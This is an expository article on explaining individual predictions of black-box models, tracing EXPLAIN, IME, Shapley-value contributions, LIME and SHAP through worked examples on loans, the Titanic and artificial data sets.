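# Explaining a black-box model or a single prediction: IME, SHAP and related feature-contribution methods

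## What is the difference between explaining a model and explaining one prediction?

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how likely a patient is to have a heart attack. In machine learning, a program fits this rule to past cases with known outcomes. Each input variable, like income or age, is called a feature. A complete set of feature values, such as one borrower's file, is an instance, written x. The model is a function f, and f(x) is its prediction for that instance, which may be a quantity (a price) or the probability of a class ("will repay").

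Some models are short enough to understand by reading them. The textbook chapter *Introduction* gives the example of the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Anyone can see from the formula how a change in weight affects the result. Readers can't do this with a neural network that has thousands of coefficients (the numbers set during training) or an ensemble that combines hundreds of decision trees. The same chapter puts the point at which most people can no longer follow a model closer to 10 coefficients than to 100.

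People often call such models black boxes. General explanation methods use the term more strictly, for a model that an analyst may query with any inputs but may not look inside. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, deliberately accept this restriction and use only changes to the inputs and the resulting outputs. This loses any information the internals could have provided, but it lets one method work for every type of model. An analyst can therefore compare a neural network with a decision tree on equal terms, and a firm that replaces its model can keep the explanation tool its staff already understand.

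An explanation of one prediction is usually a list of contributions. A contribution, written φ, is a signed number for one feature value in one instance. It is positive if the value pushes the prediction up and negative if the value pushes it down. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of a Titanic passenger, an adult woman travelling in third class. The prior probability of survival was 32%, and a simple model predicts 67% for her. Only her sex raises the prediction. Her third-class ticket lowers it, and her being an adult lowers it slightly.

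A feature's importance, unlike its contribution to a single prediction, is measured over a whole population of instances and has no sign. For example, sex could be the most important feature in a model of survival on the Titanic, even though it raises the predicted chance of survival for women and lowers it for men.

### One loan model, two questions

Imagine a bank that lends to applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.70. The average prediction over all applicants is 0.80. For one applicant, Ana, the model predicts 0.55, and the bank refuses her. An instance-level explanation accounts for the gap of −0.25 between her prediction and the average. Suppose her missed payments contribute −0.30, her existing debts −0.05 and her income +0.10. Her missed payments are then the main reason the bank refused her, while her income counted in her favour.

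The bank's head of lending, by contrast, wants to know what drives refusals in general. That calls for a model-level explanation, which may well put income at the top, because incomes vary a great deal among applicants and only a few have ever missed a payment. Both explanations can be right. A letter telling Ana that the bank mostly refuses people for low income would be true of the model but wrong about her case. The head of lending would make the opposite mistake by concluding from Ana's file that the model mainly screens for missed payments. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that matter globally may not matter in a local context, and vice versa.

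They also tie the two levels to two decisions. A doctor has to decide whether to trust one prediction enough to act on it, while whoever puts the model into service has to decide whether it will behave reasonably on new cases. *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, a chapter from the same textbook as the body mass index example, describes a patient who had a heart attack after receiving a very low risk score, where the task is to find out what produced the wrong prediction. In its companion chapter, *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration*, a developer asks which medical measurements the model could do without and whether its predictions are extremely wrong for some group of patients.

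Explaining one prediction at a time is also easier. A linear model has a single list of coefficients that holds for every instance. A complex model has no summary that short, but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) argues that the relationships between features and output are simpler to describe for a single instance. This is much of the appeal of instance-level methods, but it also raises the question of what we can infer about other instances from one.

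### The model and the world

Ana and the head of lending have so far learned only about the model, not about who repays loans. The contribution of −0.30 describes how the model treats missed payments. It doesn't show whether people who miss payments actually default more often, and the model may be wrong about that.

*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) distinguishes instance explanations, which give the impact of feature values on one prediction, from model explanations, which usually aggregate many instance explanations. The true causal relationships behind the data are unknown except in artificial domains, where the researcher has built them in. Robnik-Šikonja therefore argues that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction. An explanation of a wrong prediction is correct if it shows what made the model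 produce that prediction.

An accurate explanation of a classifier's prediction can still mislead a reader about the subject being classified. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. Their explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation described the classifier accurately and exposed a fault that was not apparent from its accuracy, but a reader would have been wrong to take it as a finding about how atheists write.

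Artificial data allow a cleaner test because the true rule is known. In the Monks1 data set, the class is 1 if attribute 1 equals attribute 2, or if attribute 5 has the value 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained two models on it and explained their predictions for the same instance, for which both conditions held. A neural network had learned both parts of the rule, and its explanation assigned contributions to attributes 1, 2 and 5. A naive Bayes classifier treats attributes as independent within each class, so it cannot represent the equality of two attributes. Its explanation assigned zero to attributes 1 and 2 and a large positive contribution to attribute 5. The two models made similar, correct predictions, and each explanation was faithful to its model, but only the network's explanation matched the rule that produced the data. With real data, where the rule is unknown, a reader could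 easily mistake the zeros for evidence that attributes 1 and 2 do not matter.

Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes the process as a series of layers: people capture part of the world as data, fit a model to the data, and then explain the model. Any conclusion about the world that is drawn from the explanation depends on all of these layers. How well the explanation reflects the world depends on how well the model performs, and Robnik-Šikonja likewise reports that more accurate models have tended to allow better explanations. High accuracy gives little assurance, though, if the test data share the defects of the training data, as the newsgroup messages did. Molnar adds that several models often perform about equally well but have different interpretations, which leaves it unclear which of them, if any, should be taken to describe the world.

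### A model in which one plot serves both levels

For one class of models, the additive ones, the two levels fit together neatly. A model is additive if its output is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a single feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use this example:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4

Both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so each has an average of 0, and the average prediction is 4. The instance to explain is x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the contribution of a feature value is the difference between what the feature adds to the prediction at that value and what it adds on average:

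φᵢ(x) = βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ] = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

where E[Xᵢ] is the average value of the feature. For the instance at hand this gives

φ₁ = 2 × (1/2 − 0) = +1

φ₂ = −3 × (1/3 − 0) = −1

One feature raises the prediction by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so the prediction is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, exactly the average. A prediction can therefore equal the average even when individual features affect it.

If x₂ changes to −1 and x₁ stays the same, the contribution of x₂ becomes +3 and the prediction rises to 8. The contribution of x₁ is still +1, because x₂ does not occur in the term for x₁. In an additive model, a feature value therefore contributes the same amount in every instance in which it occurs, and an analyst can draw one curve per feature, plotting its contribution against its value. Here the curves are the straight lines 2x₁ and −3x₂. They give an overview of the model and also explain any single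 prediction, which is the sum of the contributions read from the curves plus the average prediction of 4. Statisticians and physicians used charts based on this principle, called nomograms, to calculate predictions by hand long before anyone applied the idea to black-box models.

Even for this model, a feature's contribution and its importance are different numbers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measure a feature's importance by the standard deviation of its contributions. This is about 1.15 for x₁ and 1.73 for x₂, so x₂ is about 1.5 times as important as x₁. Yet the two contributions were equal in size in the instance above, and x₂ contributes nothing in an instance where x₂ = 0.

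The fit ends when features interact, meaning that part of the output depends on several features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of single-feature terms. If we add the term 4x₁x₂ to the example, moving x₁ from its average of 0 to 1/2 raises the prediction by 5/3 when x₂ is 1/3, but lowers it by 1 when x₂ is −1. The value x₁ = 1/2 therefore has no single effect that a curve could record. An analyst can still draw a curve by averaging the contributions of each value over all the instances that have it, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do for models in general. Here the averaged curves are 2x₁ and −3x₂, the same as without the interaction, so they are correct as averages but a poor guide to the instance with x₂ = −1.

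Most models that people call black boxes contain interactions between features, and much of their extra complexity is there to represent those interactions. One plot can explain both the model and a single prediction when there are no interactions, but such models have the least need for a special explanation method.

### Rival names and a short chronology

The two levels go by several names. Ribeiro and his co-authors call them local and global explanation, as does Molnar. Robnik-Šikonja calls them instance explanation and model explanation, and the textbook with the body mass index example calls them instance-level and dataset-level explanation. The term "dataset-level" is useful because such an explanation describes a model together with a population. If x₂ in the additive example varied only between −0.1 and 0.1, its importance would fall from 1.73 to about 0.17 without any change to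 f. Statisticians also tend to say "explanatory variable" and "observation" where machine-learning researchers say "feature" and "instance".

The word "importance" is the most confusing of these terms. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that their method gives each feature "an importance value for a particular prediction". In the terms above, this value is a signed contribution. Readers of a "feature importance" chart therefore need to check whether it concerns one instance or many.

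The methods appeared within about a decade. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published EXPLAIN, which hides one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. Lemaire and colleagues published a method with the same basic approach that year. *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja, 2009) introduced IME, the Interactions-based Method for Explanation, which considered all subsets of features but required a new model for each subset. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko removed the retraining, introduced a sampling procedure to reduce computation, and proved that IME's contributions are Shapley values, a 1953 solution from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Their later paper, online in 2013 and in print in 2014, added the model-level curves and importances.

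In 2016, Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the black box near one instance. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that groups LIME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method and four other methods into one class.

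## How does IME divide a prediction among its inputs?

When features interact, an explanation method needs a rule for dividing their joint effect among them, and IME provides one. IME was developed in response to the failures of EXPLAIN, a simpler method that measures each feature separately.

### Hiding one feature at a time

EXPLAIN compares a prediction with the average prediction when one feature's value is unknown. Most models need a value for every input, so the analyst can't simply delete one. As Robnik-Šikonja describes the method, EXPLAIN puts each possible value of the feature into the instance in turn and averages the resulting predictions, weighting each value by how common it is. The contribution of feature i is the difference between the original prediction and this average:

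φᵢ(x) = f(x) − Σₐ P(Xᵢ = a) · f(x with xᵢ replaced by a)

The sum runs over every value a that the feature can take. For a numerical feature such as income, EXPLAIN divides the range into intervals, uses each interval's midpoint as a replacement value, and weights it by the interval's probability.

A variant of EXPLAIN measures the change in log-odds instead of the change in probability. Its authors call the result the weight of evidence. If p is the original prediction and pᵢ the average prediction with feature i hidden, then

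WEᵢ(x) = log₂[p / (1 − p)] − log₂[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two features. A feature that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.80 contributes 0.30 on the plain difference scale, while one that raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 contributes only 0.04. Their weights of evidence are 2 and about 2.4, because the first feature multiplies the odds by four and the second by more than five. Weight of evidence is infinite when a model predicts exactly 0 or 1, and Robnik-Šikonja's software corrects the estimated probabilities. Regression models can use only the plain difference, because their predictions, such as prices, have no odds.

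EXPLAIN can handle some strong interactions. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a three-way exclusive-or, where the class is 1 if an odd number of the attributes A₁, A₂ and A₃ equal 1, and a fourth attribute, A₄, is irrelevant. The instance has the values 1, 0, 1 and 1, so it belongs to class 0, and a perfect model gives that class a probability of 1. Hiding any one of the three relevant attributes makes both classes equally likely, so the probability of class 0 falls to 0.5. Each relevant attribute therefore gets a contribution of 0.5, while A₄ gets 0 because hiding it changes nothing.

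These contributions identify the right attributes, but their sum is too large. They add up to 1.5, while the prediction of 1 is only 0.5 above the average prediction of 0.5.

With a different logical rule, OR, EXPLAIN misses the relevant features altogether. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of someone who understands logic evaluating "1 OR 1" with one of the values masked. The answer is still 1, whichever value is masked, because the other is enough to settle it. EXPLAIN therefore gives both inputs a contribution of 0.

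For example, suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant who has missed payments or high debts, and one applicant has both. Hiding either one alone doesn't change the refusal, so an explanation based on EXPLAIN would list neither as a reason.

### From coalitions to contributions

IME avoids this by hiding features in every possible combination. A coalition is a subset S of the features whose values are treated as known. The value function v(S) is the rule for what the model is taken to predict when only those values are known. In the 2010 version of IME, v(S) is the average prediction over all possible combinations of values for the remaining features, with the features in S fixed at their values in the instance. The prediction difference is then

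Δ(S) = v(S) − v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty coalition, so v(∅) is the average prediction when nothing is known. With all n features known, Δ(N) is the full gap between the prediction for the instance and that average.

There are 2ⁿ coalitions but only n features, so IME has to condense the differences into one number per feature. It does so in two steps. It first treats each Δ(S) as a sum of interaction terms, one for every non-empty subset W of S. A "subset" here may be a single feature, in which case the term I(W) is just that feature's effect on its own. The terms follow one after another from the smallest subsets upward:

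I(S) = Δ(S) − Σ I(W), summed over all non-empty subsets W smaller than S

I(S) is the part of the joint effect of the features in S that their smaller subsets do not account for. These terms always exist and are unique, because the equation for each subset introduces exactly one new unknown.

The last step is to divide each interaction equally among its members:

φᵢ = Σ I(W) / |W|, summed over all subsets W that contain i

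where |W| is the number of features in W. Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify the equal split in a single sentence: the features involved can be treated as equally responsible, since the interaction would not exist without any one of them.

In the OR example, two binary inputs have four possible combinations, and three of them give 1, so the average output is 3/4. Knowing that either input is 1 raises the expected output to 1.

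| Known inputs | Expected output | Δ | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| the first only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| the second only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| both | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 − (1/4 + 1/4) = −1/4 |

The interaction is negative because the inputs overlap: together they achieve no more than either does alone. Each input keeps its own 1/4 and takes half of the −1/4, which gives

φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8

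The two contributions add up to 1/4, exactly the distance from the average of 3/4 to the output of 1.

The interaction terms also show that EXPLAIN goes wrong by not dividing interactions among the features involved. Hiding feature i removes every interaction that contains i, so EXPLAIN's contribution for i is the sum of all those interactions, provided both methods draw replacement values in the same way. In the OR example this is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. In the three-way exclusive-or, nothing can be predicted until all three attributes are known, so the only non-zero interaction is the one among all three, which is 1/2. EXPLAIN counts this interaction three times by giving the whole 1/2 to each attribute, whereas IME gives each attribute a third of it, or 1/6.

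The interaction model from the previous section, f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 4, works the same way. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, x₁ has an effect of 1 on its own and an interaction of 2/3 with x₂. EXPLAIN assigns the full 5/3 to x₁, while IME splits the interaction equally between the two inputs and assigns 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 to x₁.

Writers disagree on what IME stands for. The blog post *understanding ime shapley values* (2019) gives "Interactions-based Method for Explanation", the survey *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives "Interactions Methods for Explanations", and Robnik-Šikonja uses the abbreviation without spelling it out. Both names fit the procedure, which computes interactions and then contributions.

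### Why the result is the Shapley value

IME's contributions are the Shapley values of a game in which the features are the players and Δ(S) is what each coalition earns. The Shapley value has its own formula, which doesn't mention interactions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ], summed over all coalitions S without i

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S join before feature i when the features join one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the coalition S. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when it joins, over all possible orders. In the OR example, whichever input joins first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/8.

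To prove this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko write out the interactions, count how often each Δ appears, and simplify the resulting series with an integral. We can also see more quickly why the two formulas agree. An interaction takes effect only when its last member joins. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives an equal share of the interaction.

IME was new in using Shapley values to explain a single prediction from any kind of classifier. Shapley values already had other uses in machine learning. *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* (2023) lists a regression method based on them from 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves mention earlier work that used them to select features. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* is therefore too broad in crediting Štrumbelj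 and Kononenko with first bringing Shapley values to machine learning.

Shapley showed that his solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms, whose implications for a model are not immediately obvious.

The efficiency axiom requires the contributions to add up to Δ(N), the difference between the model's prediction for the instance and its average prediction. This lets an analyst compare contributions across instances and across models. But each feature gets only one number, so the effects of interactions have to be included in those numbers. Each input in "1 OR 1" gets 1/8, as would each of two inputs that independently added 1/8, so a reader can't tell the two situations apart from the contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko left identifying the most important individual interactions to future work. *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* later used IME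 and SHAP to look for groups of features that might interact.

Some methods do not require efficiency. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes Quantitative Input Influence, which can use either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight. In the three-way exclusive-or, it would assign 1/8 to each relevant attribute, for a total of 3/8, although the prediction is 1/2 above the average.

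Symmetry requires equal contributions for two features that have the same effect on every coalition. For example, missed payments and high debts must get equal contributions if the model treats them identically. This is hard to dispute as a description of the model, but it may not answer the reader's question. If an applicant's debts grew because she had missed payments, she might reasonably want to know more about the missed payments, since they came first. The game contains no information about that order.

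Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets 0. Whether a feature changes a coalition's value depends on the value function. If the analyst draws the hidden values from their distribution given the known ones, a feature that the model ignores can still change v(S), because it carries information about other features.

The converse of the axiom doesn't hold either, so a feature can have a contribution of 0 and still affect the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore claim too much when they conclude that the contributions will reveal the influence of feature values whatever the classifier has learned. For the instance x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = −1 in the interaction model above, x₁ raises the prediction by 1 on its own but lowers it by 1 once x₂ is known. These effects average out, and IME assigns x₁ a contribution of exactly 0 even though it changes the prediction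 in every order. If the output were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, like a classifier's, x₁'s contribution would still be 0.

Additivity concerns sums of games, so if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's contribution to the whole must equal the sum of its contributions to the two parts. This is convenient for models that add up many decision trees. It is less helpful to a bank that approves loans when the model's output reaches 0.70, because the bank can't tell whether the total reaches 0.70 by checking each part against that threshold and adding the yes-or-no answers. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko singled out the other three axioms as particularly interesting for explanation. In their 2014 paper they interpret additivity as a property of contributions across instances, but they don't argue that users of an explanation need it.

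### Additivity and the equal split are choices

Additivity is less intuitive than the other axioms, but the uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on it. In a game with only one non-zero interaction, I(W), the other three axioms are enough to determine the division. Features outside W never change anything, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom. The members of W are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to I(W). Each member therefore gets I(W)/|W|, which is IME's equal split. Every game is a sum of such games, and additivity lets us divide each one separately and add up the results.

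Without additivity, other rules can satisfy the remaining axioms of efficiency, symmetry and dummy. For example, we could measure the average size of each feature's effect on joining, ignoring its sign, and divide Δ(N) in proportion to these sizes. For the instance "1 OR 0", this rule gives 3/16 to the 1 and 1/16 to the 0, where IME gives 3/8 and −1/8. IME's answer seems better here, since learning that an input is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. But this example only supports IME over one other rule, and doesn't show that every good explanation must satisfy additivity.

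The equal split is also open to question. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, another textbook chapter, gives an example from the Titanic, with a starting survival probability of 20.5%. Travelling in second class lowers the probability by 7 percentage points, and being a boy raises it by 20.2. Adding these effects gives 33.7% for a boy in second class, but 90.7% of such boys survived. The chapter notes that we can regard the missing 57 points as an extra effect of second class for boys, or of being a boy for those in second class.

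If all 57 points of the interaction go to being a boy, second class contributes −7 and being a boy +77.2. Giving them all to second class changes the contributions to +50 and +20.2, and splitting them equally gives +21.5 and +48.7. All three divisions add up to the same total, but the contribution of second class is negative in the first and positive in the other two. The data cannot show which division is right, because the interaction belongs to the combination of the two features. The equal split is a good default because it favours neither feature, but +21.5 is not a measured effect of the ticket.

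### Three versions of IME

IME has used the same rule to divide Δ since 2009, but its method of calculating Δ has changed, which changes the contributions.

In the original version, Strumbelj and colleagues trained a new model for each coalition S, using only the features in S, and used it to classify the instance again. This avoids averaging over replacement values, but it requires training 2ⁿ models for n features, which is more than a million for 20 features. It also requires the training data and the learning algorithm, so this version does not work on a black box in the strict sense.

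Retraining also means that the contributions no longer explain the original model's prediction. Suppose a file records an applicant's income in both dollars and euros, and the bank's model uses only the dollar figure. A model retrained without the dollar figure would learn to use the euro figure just as well. Each figure would then get half of the credit, although the bank's model ignores the euro figure. Such contributions describe what an algorithm could learn from the features, which may be useful to someone collecting data.

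The 2010 version keeps the original model and replaces the hidden values, giving every possible value the same weight. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose uniform weights to avoid assuming in advance that some values matter more than others. The effect can be large when a value is rare. For example, a model might predict a repayment probability of 0.80 for applicants without missed payments and 0.50 for the 5% who have missed one. With uniform weights, the average prediction is 0.65, so a missed payment contributes −0.15 and a clean record +0.15. With the actual frequencies, the average is 0.785, and the contributions are −0.285 and +0.015.

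The 2010 paper defines IME as drawing hidden values uniformly. According to *Explaining by Removing*, Merrick and Taly read it that way, but Lundberg and Lee took IME to draw them from the training data. The confusion may come from the paper's description of its sampling procedure, which refers to "a random instance" without repeating that an instance can be any combination of values, including ones that never occur in the data.

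By 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko allowed the feature values to follow any distribution in which the features are independent, and they covered regression as well as classification. They define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known values. Computing this generally requires knowing how the features depend on each other, but under independence the known values don't change the distribution of the hidden ones. Independence also makes it straightforward to estimate the contributions by random sampling, which is useful because calculating them exactly takes exponential time.

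For one type of model, the same group found a way to avoid both retraining and sampling hidden values. *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) considers a network that represents each class as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. This network can predict from a subset of the features by dropping the others from the means and covariances of these distributions. Robnik-Šikonja's later software for IME offers several generators for the hidden values, only one of which assumes independent features.

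*PredDiff* (2021) keeps EXPLAIN's comparison between the predictions with and without a feature, but averages over the hidden values according to how likely they are given the remaining values. This different value function can change the contributions as much as the choice between EXPLAIN and IME does.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained two correct predictions of a bird in the Zoo data set, where the task is to identify types of animals. A decision tree relied only on the animal's feathers, while a random forest, which combines many trees, also used its two legs, its lack of teeth and several other features.

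The Monks1 example from the previous section is a harder test of IME. In that instance, attributes 1 and 2 were equal and attribute 5 was 1, so it met both conditions for class 1. EXPLAIN would give every attribute a contribution of 0 for the neural network, because changing any single attribute leaves at least one condition in place.

IME gives credit to all three relevant attributes. Attributes 1 and 2 have three possible values each and attribute 5 has four, so with uniform values a perfect model predicts class 1 half of the time. For this instance, IME would assign 1/3 to attribute 5 and 1/12 each to attributes 1 and 2. Attribute 5 gets twice as much as the other two combined, although each condition is sufficient by itself and a reader who thinks in terms of conditions might expect an even split. The difference arises because the overlap between the conditions is an interaction of −1/2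 among the three attributes. IME divides this equally among them, so two thirds of the reduction falls on attributes 1 and 2.

The network and the naive Bayes classifier compared on Monks1 do not perform equally well in general. In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko show another instance, where attribute 5 has the value 2 and only the equality makes the class 1. Naive Bayes gets this instance wrong, and a boosted ensemble of decision trees gets it right. The explanations show that both models treat the value 2 as evidence against class 1, and that their predictions differ because only the ensemble has learned that the equality matters.

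Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a neural network and a set of bagged decision trees (trees fitted to random resamples of the data) on a data set called cRedundant, and the two models performed equally well. The data set has five numerical features, and the class is 1 if A₁ > 0.5, A₂ > 0.7 or A₃ < 0.4. The other two features, A₄ and A₅, are copies of A₁ and A₂. For an instance with A₁ = 0.96, A₂ = 0.72 and A₃ = 0.67, both models' explanations give A₁ and A₂ positive contributions and A₃ a negative one. The network's explanation also credits the copies, while the trees' explanation credits only one feature from each pair.

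Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that the explanations differ because they show what each model has learned. This is correct, but the difference can be surprisingly large. To see this, we can replace the trained models with two exact rules. One rule uses only A₁, A₂ and A₃. The other also gives class 1 if A₄ > 0.5 or A₅ > 0.7. The two rules agree on every instance in the data, because A₄ always equals A₁ and A₅ always equals A₂. If we draw all features independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average output is 0.79 for the shorter rule and about 0.93 for the longer one. The contribution of A₁ is about 0.13 under the shorter rule and about 0.02 under the longer one.

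Sharing the credit with a copy would explain a drop by half, but this drop is much larger. The rest comes from instances in which A₁ and A₄ have different values. Such instances cannot occur in the data, but independent sampling often produces them, and the two rules disagree only on them. IME's contributions therefore reflect a real difference between the rules, but on instances for which neither will ever have to make a prediction. This difference may matter to someone who wants to know how a program behaves on arbitrary inputs, but it probably should not matter to a loan officer who sees only real applicants.

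### How often the choice between EXPLAIN and IME matters

Robnik-Šikonja, who helped develop both EXPLAIN and IME, reports that the two methods mostly produce similar explanations in practice, despite IME's theoretical advantages with redundant features and "or" rules. He takes this as a sign that real problems contain few redundant features, and even fewer of exactly equal strength. He argues that if one feature is stronger than another that carries the same information, the learning algorithm will select the stronger one and the model will contain no redundancy.

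He offers this observation as practical advice to users of the software, without a measured comparison, and his reason probably doesn't hold for every kind of model. The network trained on cRedundant used both copies of a feature instead of selecting one. Ensembles may also spread their reliance over related features, as the random forest did with the bird. An "or" rule causes the same problem even without redundant attributes, when an instance satisfies more than one of its conditions. The applicant with both missed payments and high debts is one example, and rejected applicants may well have several things counting against them.

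The software's description, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, says that EXPLAIN is fast but might miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly, and that IME is slower because it samples from all subsets of features. Robnik-Šikonja suggests running both on a sample of instances and attributes, and using EXPLAIN for the rest if the results are similar. This is sensible for an overview of a model. For a single decision that someone may contest, a quick additional check is to add up EXPLAIN's contributions and compare the total with the gap between the prediction and the average. A large mismatch, such as a total of 0 against a gap of 1/4 for "1 OR 1", means that the inputs interact and that the choice of method matters for that instance.

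## How are LIME and SHAP related to IME?

IME, LIME and SHAP all hide parts of an instance, run the black box again and record the new prediction. IME uses the Shapley value to calculate contributions from these predictions, while LIME fits a simple model to them. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", which introduced SHAP, connected the two approaches by showing that a fit like LIME's also yields Shapley values if the predictions have the right weights.

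### How LIME fits a simple model near one instance

LIME first represents the instance as a list of components that a person can recognise, each of which can be present or absent. The components are words for a text and super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for an image. The black box may use different inputs, such as numerical codes for words, but the explanation refers only to the components.

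LIME then makes many altered copies of the instance. In each copy, it keeps a random number of randomly chosen components and removes the rest by deleting words or greying out super-pixels. It runs the black box on every copy and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to errors on copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the general objective as

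ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where G is a class of simple models, L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations they use

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which components the copy keeps, and D is a distance. The penalty Ω is infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected components by ordinary least squares.

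The kernel width σ controls how far a copy can be from the instance and still influence the fit. We can see its effect in a small model that Lundberg and Lee invented for a user study. A patient's sickness score is 5 with exactly one of two symptoms (fever and cough), 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Suppose the patient has both symptoms, LIME uses each of the four possible copies once, and the squared distance is the number of symptoms removed.

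| Kernel width σ | Weight with one symptom removed | Weight with both removed | Coefficient of each symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −2.86 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | +0.78 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | +1 |

With a narrow kernel, each coefficient is close to −3, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. EXPLAIN would give exactly −3. With a wide kernel, the patient with no symptoms gets almost as much weight as the others, and the coefficients become positive. The sign changes at a width of about 1.4.

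Both coefficient signs are valid. Losing one symptom would raise this patient's score, but having both makes it 2 points higher than a healthy person's. A reader needs to know the kernel width to tell which of these facts the coefficients reflect.

LIME can also fail when no linear model fits well. At a width of 1, the fitted model in this example predicts 2.58 for the patient, whose score is 2, and 4.28 for a healthy person, whose score is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user. They also point out that the chosen components cannot express some behaviour. For example, a list of super-pixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

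### SHAP's three properties

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right. They define additive feature attribution methods as those whose explanation has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is hidden. "Additive" describes the explanation here, and the black box itself may be full of interactions. LIME's linear model has this form, as do the contributions of IME. Lundberg and Lee also include DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network.

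They then state three properties that such an explanation should have. Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the contributions add up to the prediction f(x). This is the efficiency axiom from the previous section, with φ₀ as the average prediction. Missingness means that a component absent from the instance, such as a word that a message doesn't contain, gets a contribution of 0. Missingness has no effect on a loan file in which every field has a value.

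The third property, consistency, compares two models. Suppose a bank revises its model so that, whichever other features are known, learning about an applicant's missed payments changes the prediction by at least as much in the positive direction as before. The contribution of missed payments must then not fall. In symbols, if

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every coalition S without i

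then φᵢ must be at least as large for the model behind v′ as for the model behind v.

Consistency replaces the additivity axiom used in the usual argument for the Shapley value, and it is easier to justify to someone reading an explanation. It rules out the alternative rule considered earlier, which divides the total in proportion to the average size of each feature's effect. Under that rule, a feature that always adds 1 would get 1 if the other feature also adds 1, but 0 if the other feature subtracts 1, even though its effect is the same in both cases.

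According to Lundberg and Lee's main theorem, the Shapley value is the only additive explanation with all three properties. They rely on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry. Their 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, lists symmetry as an assumption, but the 2017 paper drops it as redundant.

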